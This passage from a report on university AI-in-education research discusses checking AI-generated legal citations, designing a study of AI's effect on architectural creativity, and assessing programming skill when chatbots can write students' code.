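3. Read the passage that the argument relies on, and enough of the text around it to see whether the judge is deciding something or repeating what a barrister argued. If the research includes a quotation, search the judgment for the exact words.
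4. Separate the binding reason for the decision (the *ratio decidendi*) from side remarks (*obiter dicta*), which later courts don't have to follow. It often helps to ask whether the judge could have reached the same result without the statement. In *Cork v Smith*, the judge explained at length why a court may lack the power to release liquidators, but added that the hearing was not meant to decide this. The explanation is therefore a side remark, however convincing it is.
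5. Check what happened later. A higher court may have reversed the decision, another court may have declined to follow it, or Parliament may have changed the law. Commercial databases usually flag these changes, but the original judgment often won't mention them.

The checks are similar for legislation, and a second-year student could do all those the judge made in *Cork v Smith*. The judge read the real rule online and in a practitioners' textbook, looked through the neighbouring rules in case the number was a misprint, and searched the whole set of rules for phrases from the quotation.

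If the first step finds nothing, the case may still be real. An old judgment may appear only in printed law reports or a commercial database. The name may also be slightly wrong, so the student should look for cases with similar names on the same subject.

The reading takes most of the time. Suppose the first two steps take three minutes for each case and the other three take 20. Confirming that 12 cases exist would then take 36 minutes, and confirming that they support the argument would take four hours. Students with an essay due will be tempted to skip the reading. In a group of three, a supervisor could ask everyone to do the first two steps for all 12 cases and then have each student read four judgments properly, which would take each student 80 minutes.

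### How often legal AI tools make mistakes

*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, is the best-known test of specialist tools, but is now mostly of historical interest. It tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, along with GPT-4, on more than 200 legal questions. The specialist tools search a database of real legal documents before they answer, and some suppliers had advertised theirs as free of hallucinations (false information that an AI presents as fact). The specialist tools still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. The worst of them, Westlaw's, gave accurate answers only 42% of the time. The study counted any incorrect information, and any false claim that a source supports a statement, as a hallucination, so its figures include misdescribed and irrelevant cases as well as invented ones.

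*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) uses a narrower measure, counting a citation as hallucinated if the case doesn't exist or if its name doesn't match its reference number. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were hallucinated by this measure, compared with 1.23% for early versions of GPT-4o, released in mid-2024. But *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the rate did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 is several releases old, so current models may do better.

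The 1.23% and the 17% to 33% are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of citations and the second is a share of answers, each of which can contain many citations. The 1.23% also leaves out real cases that the AI misdescribed. Even a 1.23% rate of invented citations matters in a long document. If the errors are independent, a document with 12 citations has a 14% chance of including at least one that is invented, and a document with 45 has a 43% chance.

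Invented cases may also have become harder to spot without looking them up. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, which other judgments had typically cited more than 500 times. The cases GPT-4o cited had typically been cited 105 times. A student may know the landmark cases in a subject but won't know most of the others, so an unfamiliar name is no longer a strong sign that a case is invented.

### Scoring both kinds of mistake

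Suppose a supervisor gives students a research note with 12 authorities, of which 4 are false. One is an invented case, two are real cases that the note misdescribes, and one is a real case that doesn't support the argument. A student flags 5 of the 12, catching 3 of the 4 false authorities and wrongly rejecting 2 of the 8 sound ones.

Counting only the catches would reward blanket suspicion, as it would in a test made up entirely of flawed papers. A simple way to prevent this is to subtract the percentage of sound authorities that the student rejected from the percentage of false ones that they caught:

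| Approach | False authorities caught | Sound authorities rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student above | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 8 (25%) | 50 |
| Reject everything | 4 of 4 (100%) | 8 of 8 (100%) | 0 |
| Accept everything | 0 of 4 (0%) | 0 of 8 (0%) | 0 |
| Reject only cases that don't exist | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 of 8 (0%) | 25 |

The percentage of correct judgements is a worse measure. The student judged 9 of the 12 authorities correctly (75%), but someone who accepted all 12 without reading them would get 8 right (67%).

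A single exercise can't show how good a student is, because someone who picked five authorities at random would catch at least three of the four false ones about 15% of the time. The supervisor can reduce the role of luck by using several exercises and giving credit for a catch only when the student explains the error and, for a real case, points to the relevant paragraph. The number of false authorities should vary, and some notes should contain none, or students will learn to keep looking until they have found four.

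Students should write down their verdicts before the discussion and again after it. The supervisor should challenge correct verdicts as well as wrong ones, because otherwise students will learn that a challenge means they have made a mistake. The first set of verdicts alone would not show whether a student drops a sound objection under questioning. In *Cork v Smith*, the senior associate was right that there was no express power, but gave up that view when the junior confidently produced a quotation.

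### Will students still check when nobody asks?

Good scores in the mock supervisions would show that students can check an authority, but not that they will do so when they have an essay due. Students in the exercise know that they are supposed to look for errors, whereas the lawyers in the court cases mostly failed because they never looked. Any of the three lawyers at Pinsent Masons could have found the invented text within minutes.

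Nestor's team could test this by giving students another research note several weeks later, as part of their normal work and without a warning. It would count how many opened the judgments and how many noticed the errors. Students would have the legal databases but no AI. To avoid deceiving anyone, the supervisor could announce at the start of term that some of the year's materials will contain mistakes. A control group would spend the same time discussing the same authorities in an ordinary supervision, since reading cases closely might alone be enough to make students more careful.

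The exercises should also contain the kinds of mistakes that AI makes. A supervisor who invents errors may make them too obvious, or so obscure that only a specialist could find them. It would be more realistic to have a current model write the research and ask a lawyer to check it. But if 1.23% of citations are invented, the lawyer would have to check about 81 to find each invented one. The team could write the invented cases itself and take the misdescribed and irrelevant ones from real AI output. The toolkit should give the relevant paragraph numbers for every answer, because a doctoral student supervising for the first time won't have hours to check the answer key.

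Fabricated citations haven't become rarer in court. Lee knew of only two or three UK cases in February 2025 and expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now. A public tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* lists 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. Cases can rise even if AI is improving. If ten times as many people use AI for legal research and the error rate halves, there will be five times as many errors. Judges are probably also better at noticing them.

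Invented cases will probably become a smaller part of the problem, because software can check a list of citations against a database in seconds. A toolkit that was mostly about invented cases would soon be out of date, and it might do harm if students learned to trust any case that exists. Reading the cited passage, finding the binding reason for the decision and checking how later courts have treated it should remain useful for longer, and law students need these skills for their degree anyway.

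The habit of checking may be harder to keep than the skill. A graduate who has looked up 80 citations and found nothing wrong will reasonably wonder whether to check the next one. Supervisors could help by continuing to put an occasional false authority into ordinary reading after the project ends, so that students who check sometimes find one.

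## Measuring how AI affects creativity in architecture

Nobody can look up whether a building design is creative, so Michal Gath-Morad's project in the Department of Architecture relies on expert judgement. Students will do comparable design tasks with and without AI, and ai@cam says independent experts will assess the originality, variety and suitability of the results. Some tasks cover early layouts (where the rooms go and how people move between them), and others cover rendering, which turns a developed design into a realistic picture.

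The study will follow students over time as part of their normal teaching (University of Cambridge, 2026). Students will use AI tools developed in Gath-Morad's own laboratory, which makes the experts' independence more important. For the same reason, the results may not apply to a general image generator, which could lead students towards quite different buildings.

### Originality, variety and suitability

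ai@cam doesn't define the three qualities. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, describe originality as how uncommon or unique an idea is. Suitability is presumably how well a design meets the brief. Variety is how much the designs in a set differ from each other, so a single design can't have any.

Suppose the brief is a small public library with step-free access, and each student submits four layouts:

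| The student's four layouts | Originality | Variety | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four versions of a spiral ramp, all too steep for a wheelchair | High | Low | Low |
| Four versions of a plain rectangle with the desk by the door | Low | Low | High |
| A rectangle, an L-shape, a courtyard and a long thin block, all step-free | Low | High | High |

The team should report the three qualities separately. If it added them into one creativity score, the steep spirals and the plain rectangles would get the same total. It can also check part of the suitability without experts, by measuring the slope of the ramp and counting the rooms.

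AI can make each student's work more varied while making the class's work less varied overall. For example, 20 students working without AI might each draw two versions of one idea, with no two students choosing the same idea. If AI gives all of them the same four layouts, each student has four ideas instead of one, but the class has four instead of 20.

Architecture students report that AI helps them explore more options. In *Gen-AI-tecture* (2026), one said they would normally stop after two or three room layouts, but could quickly try five or six with AI. A teacher who marks each student's work separately would see this improvement, but not whether the class's designs were becoming more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) makes the same point about essays, which can improve in quality while becoming more alike in a way that marking for quality can't detect.

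To measure variety across a class, someone who doesn't know which designs used AI could sort all the designs into types and calculate the share of pairs that differ in type. Twenty designs make 190 pairs. If there are four types with five designs each, 79% of the pairs differ. If one type has 14 designs and the other three have two each, only about half of the pairs differ, although there are still four types.

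The team should calculate variety separately for designs made with and without AI, and only compare designs for the same brief. If half the students in a class use AI, only about a quarter of the pairs of designs are both AI-assisted, so a class-wide figure won't show much of the similarity between them until nearly everyone uses AI. Each class also gives only one variety figure per condition, and a couple of eccentric students can change it.

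### Design fixation and the stage of the work

Design fixation means settling early on a familiar or suggested design and exploring too few others. Jansson and Smith first demonstrated it experimentally in 1991. They gave participants design problems, such as a bicycle rack for a car, and those who were shown an example solution tended to repeat its features in their own designs. Jansson and Smith called this "a blind adherence to a set of ideas".

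The effect is less certain than its fame suggests. *Fixation effects*, a later experiment on the same question, reports that attempts to replicate it were largely unsuccessful, and that what looked like fixation was closely related to how familiar people already were with existing solutions. But the later participants came from different design disciplines and had different levels of experience, so the failures don't rule the effect out.

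A layout from an AI is also an example solution, and the student sees it before having time to think of another. A student who asks for a library layout and gets a rectangle with the desk by the door may spend the next hour moving the desk rather than trying other shapes. By the rendering stage, the student has already decided where the walls go, so the AI has fewer design choices to narrow. It may just save an afternoon of work on lighting and materials.

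This is a reasonable expectation, but rendering still involves choices, and an image generator may add a window that isn't in the plan. *Students’ Perceptions of Generative AI Image Tools in Design Education* (Huh, Miri and Tracy, 2025) found that architecture students were less willing to accept AI in later stages of design, where they thought originality and critical judgement mattered more. The team should record how long each rendering takes. If students take one hour instead of four and the experts rate the results equally, the AI has saved labour. Some students might then spend the three hours on another layout, which would make the AI useful for creativity too.

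The best evidence on how AI affects different stages of creative work comes from writing. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 333 people and AI agents write stories in chains. One contributor planned the story, another wrote it, and others reviewed and revised it twice. Stories written entirely by AI were more creative but less diverse than those written entirely by people. When a person planned the story and AI did the rest, the stories were as creative as the all-AI ones and more diverse. When a person did the revising instead, the stories were also more diverse than the all-AI ones, but less creative. This suggests that architecture students should sketch some layouts before they use AI.

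*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) reports results that seem to conflict with those of the chain experiment. Texts were more diverse when AI suggested the ideas and people wrote the final version than when people supplied the ideas and AI wrote. For scientific hypotheses, people given AI ideas produced even more diverse work than people working alone. The two results may be compatible, because in the chain experiment AI revised the stories twice after people wrote them. Diversity may depend on who finishes the work as well as who starts it. Diversity was also usually higher when the AI drew on several models and personas instead of one model. A class that shares one laboratory tool may therefore produce more similar designs than a class whose students choose their own tools.

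Both experiments used short texts. A floor plan has to satisfy many more constraints, so there may be less diversity to lose.

### Running a fair comparison

A student can't design the same library twice without reusing ideas, so the team needs two briefs of similar difficulty, such as a library and a health centre with the same floor area, number of rooms and time limit. A few students from another year could try both without AI to check that the experts rate them similarly. A computer would then assign students to four groups:

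| Group | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Library with AI | Health centre without AI |
| 2 | Library without AI | Health centre with AI |
| 3 | Health centre with AI | Library without AI |
| 4 | Health centre without AI | Library with AI |

Each brief now appears equally often with and without AI, and equally often first and second, so an easier brief or tiredness in the second task can't be mistaken for an effect of AI. For the rendering tasks, everyone should start from the same finished buildings, or the experts will partly be rating the layouts again.

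Students working without AI should have the books and websites that architects ordinarily use. If they have nothing to look at, the AI could appear to help merely because it provides pictures. In a controlled experiment in design education, Ge and Hou found that both abstract pictures and image generators enhanced creativity.

Like the psychology students' evaluations, the designs need to be marked anonymously, but someone also has to remove any signs of the software and put all the designs in the same format. Each expert rates the designs without first discussing them with the others.

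The usual method for measuring creativity is the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Jeffries (2012) explains in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* that the judges must know the field but get no explicit criteria for creativity. It is enough that they agree one product is more creative than another, even if they can't say why.

A detailed checklist can be worse than this approach, even though this approach sounds circular. In *Generative AI–Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026), Xiao, Jiang and colleagues asked judges to score drawings for clarity, detail and visual communication. A clear, detailed drawing of an ordinary box would score well on all three, so the scores can't show whether AI made the designs more original.

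Gath-Morad's experts rate three qualities, so they need at least a one-sentence definition of each. They can then judge for themselves what counts as original in a library. If their originality and suitability ratings are almost identical for every design, they are probably just recording how much they like each one. Cseh and Jeffries note in *A scattered CAT* that researchers consider the technique a "gold standard" but that choices of procedure affect its reliability. The team should therefore settle the number of judges, the rating scale and the instructions before anyone sees a design.

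### How many experts are enough

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between the designs, rather than the whims of a particular judge. If one judge's ratings have reliability r, the average of k judges has reliability

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one judge's scores have a reliability of 0.4, the average of five judges' scores has a reliability of 5 × 0.4 / (1 + 4 × 0.4), or about 0.77. Ten judges would raise it to 0.87, so the second five add much less than the first five. Noise spreads out the scores, so a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations would appear as about 0.44 with five judges and 0.32 with one.

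The formula assumes that the judges make independent errors. Five architects who trained under the same professor may share tastes and so agree with each other more than with architects elsewhere. High agreement also doesn't prove that the judges are judging creativity, since they may all be impressed by a dramatic sunset in an image.

In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, four professors and four senior students rated every drawing, but their average ratings had a reliability of only 0.157 for the first designs and 0.208 for the revised ones. The higher figure implies a reliability of about 0.03 for a single judge, so it would take about 100 such judges to reach 0.77. The judges received a short explanation of the criteria but did no practice ratings. The designs may also have been too similar to rank, since most came from engineering students who had 30 minutes to draw. A Cambridge team could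 check for this problem before the trial by having its experts rate 20 designs from an earlier year.

### What earlier experiments found

The experiment that drew attention to AI's effect on variety used short stories. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had used AI.

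Writers with up to five ideas from AI scored 8.1% higher than unaided writers for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, whether the story suited its readers and could become a book). People who had done worse on an earlier creativity test gained the most, and the most creative gained little. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to each other. Their similarity rose by about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is about 9% of the 8.1-point range among unaided writers' stories.

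Each writer therefore had a good reason to use the AI, even though the stories as a whole became less varied. The same could happen in an architecture studio, where students get no extra marks for making the class's work more varied.

Holzner and colleagues pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found a similar result. People with AI were 0.27 standard deviations more creative than people without it, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. The drop in diversity is large, but the estimate rests on only six comparisons, two of which come from Doshi and Hauser's experiment.

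The results for design are less consistent. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), designers sketched ideas for a chatbot's avatar with the image generator Midjourney, with Google's image search, or with no outside inspiration. The Midjourney group was the most fixated and produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas than the group with no outside inspiration. *Inkspire* (2025), which reviews this experiment, describes the evidence on AI and fixation as contradictory.

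Xiao and colleagues' experiment is closer to Gath-Morad's subject. In spring 2024, 36 students, mostly not architects, designed a research laboratory and then revised it using either the image generator DALL-E 3 or a website of real buildings. On a five-point scale, the AI group's average rose from 2.82 to 2.90, while the other group's fell from 2.92 to 2.79. The AI group therefore gained 0.58 standard deviations relative to the other group, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.48 to a gain of 1.64. This range is too wide to show whether AI did harm, made no difference or helped a great deal.

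Weaker students seemed to benefit more from AI, as weaker writers did in Doshi and Hauser's study. But Xiao and colleagues used the first set of ratings to decide which students were weaker, and those ratings had a reliability of 0.157, so many students were probably put in the wrong group.

Using AI may lower students' confidence even when it doesn't make their designs worse. The AI group's belief in their general creativity fell relative to the other group's. *The hidden costs of AI-assisted ideation* found something similar with 35 design students, who produced 214 concepts with and without ChatGPT. Two experts who didn't know which concepts involved ChatGPT found no detectable difference in creativity, but students were less confident in the ideas they had produced with it. However, the students always worked without ChatGPT first and on the same brief, so they may have been bored or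 have already used their best ideas by the time they used it.

Other researchers are more optimistic. Ge and Hou found that image generators improved creativity both when people were producing ideas and when they were narrowing them down. IIDA's *This research says AI can make you more creative* describes a study in which Tilanka Chandrasekera of Oklahoma State University had students design furniture. Those in the AI group scored higher on creativity even when they didn't have the tool. Chandrasekera thinks they carried forward something they had learned from the AI, but they may have been more creative to begin with.

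It isn't clear why these results differ. Some experiments compared using AI with using no aid, while others compared it with using a good source of examples, and the design tasks ranged from an avatar to a laboratory. The image generators in the 2024 experiments are also now old. Newer ones follow instructions better, which should help a student who has an idea but might not help one who is relying on the AI to supply it.

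### How the ratings can mislead

Polished pictures can make a design look better than it is. Architecture students told Taşlı Pektaş (2025) that image generators let them produce images beyond their technical skill, but that the results lacked conceptual depth. An expert who sees a polished AI picture next to a pencil plan may rate the picture as more original even if both show the same design.

For layouts, the team can have every student redraw the final design by hand in the same style. Xiao and colleagues' students all submitted sketches made on the same kind of drawing tablet, so the judges never had to compare a sketch with an AI image. Redrawing won't work for the rendering tasks, because the picture itself is being judged. The experts could instead rate particular decisions, such as the choice of materials, and check whether the picture shows the building in the plan.

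Gath-Morad's team could also measure the effect of polish directly. In *Creativity Rivalry*, Vo (2025) had 120 online raters assess light fixture designs as sketches, three-dimensional renderings and virtual rooms. The team could show half of the experts sketches of some layouts made without AI, and the other half polished versions of the same layouts. If polish alone adds 0.8 points to the originality rating, a 0.8-point lead for AI designs is not evidence that they are more original.

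Experts may recognise an AI's style even when the designs are anonymous, and those who dislike AI may mark those designs down. After rating all the designs, each expert should guess which ones were made with AI. With 40 designs, half of them made with AI, an expert who can't tell would get about 20 right, and 27 or more would suggest that they can. The team can then look at the unaided designs that experts wrongly attributed to AI. Low ratings for these would suggest a prejudice against the style, although experts might also be more likely to attribute a dull design to AI.

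The experts can easily mistake skill with the tool for creativity. Suppose two students imagine the same sunken courtyard, but only one knows how to describe it to the tool. That student gets a courtyard, while the other gets something like a hotel lobby. The experts will rate the first design as more original, although both students had the same idea. This is a particular problem in a longitudinal study, because students will get better at using the tool over the year, and their AI designs may improve for that reason alone.

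Training everyone beforehand would reduce the problem. The team could also ask students to reproduce a picture with the AI, which tests their skill without requiring any ideas. *The Prompt Richness Index* (2026) offers another measure by scoring the richness of the instructions that 23 architecture students gave to an image generator. But rich instructions may come from a clear idea as well as from skill with the tool, so the reproduction test seems better for separating the two.

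Finally, what students learn or copy from the AI in one task may affect their work in the next. This could be good, as Chandrasekera believes, or bad. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which people's work remained more alike after they stopped using AI. Either way, this distorts the comparison. Suppose AI raises an originality rating from 4 to 5, and half of the gain lasts into the next task. Students who start without AI score 4 and then 5, a difference of 1. Students who start with AI score 5 and then 4.5, a difference of 0.5. The average difference is 0.75, so the trial underestimates the effect by a quarter.

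Varying the order of the tasks lets the team detect this carryover, since the two orders give different results. It doesn't remove the carryover, because the influence runs mostly from the AI task to the unaided one. A gap of several weeks between the tasks may help. The team can also compare students on their first task only, before anything can carry over. With 40 students, that comparison has 20 in each group, which is enough to detect only a very large effect of about 0.9 standard deviations.

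## Assessing programming when AI can write the code

A computer can run a program and check its answer, so code is much easier to mark than a building design. But a working program is no longer good evidence that the student who submitted it can program, because chatbots can now write most of the code undergraduates need for coursework.

At least one of Cambridge's projects in economics and genomic medicine will look at ways to assess programming. ai@cam also says some of the six projects will study how assessment needs to change when AI can produce sophisticated work, and how teaching can help students stay responsible for decisions they make with AI's help.

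Both questions matter in economics and genomic medicine, where students mostly write code to analyse data and don't plan to become programmers. An economist might write 200 lines to estimate the effect of a minimum wage, and a geneticist might write 200 to find which variants in a patient's genome a doctor should look at. Someone may act on the result, so whoever ran the analysis should be able to explain why it is right.

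### When everyone's code works

*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, where 247 students could use AI for their programming exercises. Two of the exercises had automatic tests, which run a program and compare its output with the right answer. The median score on both was 100, and nearly everyone scored at least 90, so the scores barely distinguished good students from weak ones.

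An AI then asked each student three questions about their own code, and students had 16 minutes to type their answers. The scores for these answers were much more spread out. On the third exercise, they had almost no correlation with another AI's rating of the code's quality (−0.07), but a correlation of 0.42 with students' grades in the rest of their degree.

Neither number is conclusive. The code quality scores were bunched together, which weakens any correlation, and students who are good at exams probably do well in most kinds of exam. But if students' code still reflected their understanding, we would expect those with better code to explain it at least slightly better.

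Chatbots have worsened an old problem, which is that students can submit working programs they struggle to explain. Sarne and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which this was true of about a third of beginners whose programs passed the automatic tests.

### What an examiner may want to know

Programming involves several skills, and an examiner may care about only some of them. Suppose a student uses a survey of workers to find out whether a training scheme raised their pay. The survey records a missing wage as −99, and the student's code treats this as a wage of minus £99 an hour. Workers on the scheme and workers outside it both earn £15 an hour on average, but wages are missing for 1% of the first group and 3% of the second. The code therefore gives averages of £13.86 and £11.58, and the scheme appears to raise pay by £2.28 an hour when it had no effect. The program produces no error message,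 and both averages look like ordinary wages.

| Skill | What the student would do here |
|---|---|
| Writing code | Write the lines that calculate each group's average pay |
| Reading code | Say what those lines do with a wage of −99 |
| Finding faults | Notice that the averages are too low and trace the cause |
| Specifying a task | Decide in advance who counts as being on the scheme and how to treat missing wages |
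| Testing results | Run the code on four made-up workers whose average is easy to calculate by hand |
| Answering for a decision | Explain why it is reasonable to leave out people with missing wages, and whether the evidence justifies expanding the scheme |

AI is already very good at the first of these. In *An optimistic outlook on Teaching, Learning and Assessment for coding*, Watterson, Dabab Nahas and colleagues expect students to become "code managers" who divide a project into parts, specify each part, and test what the AI produces. They would reserve this role for senior students, because beginners don't yet know enough to spot mistakes.

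Testing also takes some skill. If all four made-up workers have a wage, the code passes the test despite its fault. An examiner could therefore give students a faulty program and ask them to write a test that exposes the fault, which requires them to think about what could go wrong.

### What AI help does to coding skill

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes the most direct experiment. Its 52 participants, mostly professional or freelance developers, used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, using written instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chatbot running on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution.

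Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered concepts, reading code and finding bugs. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because people can easily fix syntax errors with AI or a web search.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. The paper reports the gap as 17%, which doesn't match the points. The effect size was 0.74, with a plausible range from about 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

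The gap was widest for finding faults. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical AI user ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing these errors. This is plausible because some of the errors involved the same concepts as the quiz, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group's screens and sorted people by how they used the chatbot:

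| Use of the chatbot | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it take over | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

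People who asked only about concepts did about as well as those without AI. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the chatbot. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, says in its summary that the patterns don't show cause and effect.

Other studies of programming suggest less harm. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 comparisons covering 1,069 students. When the exam barred AI, students who had learned with it scored 0.06 standard deviations lower, with a plausible range from 0.36 lower to 0.24 higher. When they could use AI in the exam, they scored 0.76 higher, but this mostly measures performance with the tool.

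The average may be close to zero because students use AI in different ways, as they do in other subjects. Shen and Tamkin also told their participants to work as fast as possible, which probably encouraged copying.

Contractor and Reyes review two laboratory experiments with German university students learning Python. The results favoured AI by 0.25 and 0.42 standard deviations, but neither effect was statistically significant. The larger experiment had 107 students, too few to reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.55 standard deviations.

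Classroom studies have also found little difference. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) compares a first programming course that allowed AI with the same course in two earlier years. Students in the new version were also interviewed about their code and studied the material before class. Exam scores differed by less than 2.5% in every comparison, and no difference was statistically significant. This is reassuring about the combined changes, but the study can't separate the effect of AI from that of the interviews. Students in the earlier classes, in autumn 2023 and 2024, could also have used ChatGPT without permission.

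*Patterns of Learner-AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (2026) surveyed 210 first-year students who could use AI for coursework but not in assessments. It found five patterns of use, including one in which students used AI heavily for concepts and debugging but rarely to generate code. Students' use of AI on their own initiative did not lead to measurable gains. A survey can't rule out that weaker students turned to AI more often and would have done worse without it.

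### Four ways to assess programming

No single assessment covers all six skills:

| Method | What it tests best | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised coding without AI | Writing, reading and finding faults | Rooms and locked-down computers | Planning a long analysis and working with AI |
| Oral questioning | Reading code and answering for decisions | Examiners' time | Whether the student can make anything work |
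| Changing one's own code under supervision | Reading, testing and small amounts of writing | Setting equally difficult changes | Judgement about the analysis as a whole |
| Coursework that requires AI | Specifying, testing and criticising | Reading long records of conversations | What the student can do alone |

The first three need supervision because a ban on AI is hard to enforce without it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the second pilot, after a stricter warning. The participants had no degree at stake, so students may well be more tempted.

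The University of Glasgow's *GenAI for Assessment Guidance in Academic Year 2026-27* (2026) accepts this and divides assessment into two scenarios. In supervised assessments, students can't use AI unless the instructions expressly allow it. In unsupervised assessments, they generally can if they acknowledge it. Staff must tell students beforehand which scenario applies.

The rule is sensible because it mostly bans AI where staff can enforce the ban. However, a course co-ordinator at Glasgow can still limit AI use in take-home work, where students can easily ignore the limit. The rule also doesn't specify how much of each kind of assessment a course needs. If all of it is unsupervised, a student could pass the course without showing what they can do alone.

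**Supervised coding.** Watterson and colleagues suggest replacing some long assignments with short tests, each on one basic skill, while an assessor watches. A student might have ten minutes to find out why the average wage in the training survey is too low. These tests are quick to mark, and the assessor can see where the student gets stuck. But students could pass all of them and still be unable to plan an analysis of their own.

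In an oral exam, the examiner can ask why the student left out people with missing wages, then ask what would happen if low earners were less likely to report their wages. In September 2026, *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* reported on a workshop for computing teachers, whose most consistent objection to oral exams was that they don't scale. Sarne and colleagues cite a course in which 21 staff gave 628 students two five-minute exams each, which took about 180 staff hours, or nearly nine minutes per exam. For 100 Cambridge students, 15-minute exams would take 25 staff hours, or 50 with two examiners at each.

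Using the models for Bar-Ilan's AI examiner cost at most $1.37 per exam on average. This excludes the cost of the room and of the staff who chose the topics or handled appeals. The examiner asked about particular lines of the student's code and made its questions harder or easier depending on the answers. One student's code looked machine-written, but they could explain it step by step and scored 92. Another couldn't explain part of a loop and said they hadn't written it, but still scored 69. The second mark seems generous, and Sarne and colleagues haven't compared the AI's marks with human examiners'.

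The computing workshop also discussed having students modify their homework in real time. For the training scheme, the examiner could say that some wages are monthly instead of hourly, and give the student 20 minutes to correct the analysis without AI. An unseen change is much harder to prepare for than an explanation of the code, which a student can memorise the night before.

The difficulty of the change depends on the program the student submitted. The new wages might require one extra line in a tidy program but changes in eight places in a messy one. This may reward students for having AI tidy their code. The examiner can reduce the problem by giving marks for finding the right places and planning the change, even if the student runs out of time. With a bank of similar changes, the morning's students couldn't tell the afternoon's which one to expect.

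**Coursework that requires AI.** Imperial College London's *Programming assessment using AI* describes a Master's module with around 100 students, who must use ChatGPT to write code for the Lorenz system, then criticise the code and improve it with further prompts. The Lorenz system is a set of three equations that began as a simplified model of atmospheric convection. It suits an exercise in checking because tiny numerical errors eventually change the solution completely, but the graph keeps its familiar butterfly shape, so students can't tell whether the calculation is accurate by glancing at the graph.

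Working, properly tested code earns 12 of the 30 marks, and the critical discussion earns the other 18. Students also hand in their conversations with ChatGPT and earn credit for finding and correcting its mistakes. Imperial moved to this assignment because ChatGPT had made it trivial to build and test simple models, which was what students did in the earlier assignments. Imperial reports no results on whether students learn more from the new version.

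Students asked to hand in a chatbot conversation and a critique can have another chatbot write the critique, and the conversation they hand in may not be the only one they had. Watterson and colleagues suggest designing coursework so that completing it with AI takes more work than doing it honestly, but this is difficult when AI can complete a whole assignment from the instructions.

Giving credit for corrections also works less well as AI improves. A current model may well get the Lorenz system right the first time, leaving a careful student with little to correct. Another student might write a vague prompt on purpose to get mistakes worth correcting. Giving everyone the same faulty program to criticise would be fairer. Having students make a short change to their final code under supervision would then show whether they understood what they had submitted.

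### Combining the marks

Suppose a student scores 90 for a submitted data analysis and 45 for explaining and changing it without AI. If the analysis counts for 40% and the unaided part for 60%, the final mark is

0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 45 = 63

A second student who scores 60 for the analysis and 65 for the unaided part also gets 63. The single mark does not show that the second student understands their own work much better.

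The weights matter a great deal for students like the first one. In most British universities, a mark of 70 or more is a first, 60 to 69 an upper second, and 50 to 59 a lower second. This student would get a first if the submitted analysis counted for 56% or more of the mark, and a lower second if it counted for less than a third. Bar-Ilan's weights, 25% for code quality and 75% for the oral exam, would give the student a mark of 56.

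A weighted average also lets good coursework make up for poor understanding. If coursework counts for 40% of the final mark and AI raises everyone's coursework to about 90, every student starts with 36 points, and someone who scores only 7 on the unaided part passes with 40. The coursework then raises everyone's marks but does little to rank students. In Bar-Ilan's first exercise, the automatic test scores had a standard deviation of 1.9 and the oral scores 12.6. If the tests counted for 40% and the oral exam for 60%, a difference of one standard deviation would change the final mark by less than one point for the tests and by about 7.5 for the oral exam.

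An examiner can prevent this by requiring at least 40 on the unaided part as well as overall, which would fail the student with 7 but still pass the one with 45. Students would be more likely to fail because of one bad afternoon, so they should be able to retake that part. The examiner could also report the two marks separately, which would be more useful to an employer or future supervisor than an overall mark of 63.

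### Fairness

The 45 may reflect panic, slow typing or a misheard question rather than poor understanding. Any team that adds an oral exam or a timed test needs to plan for this.

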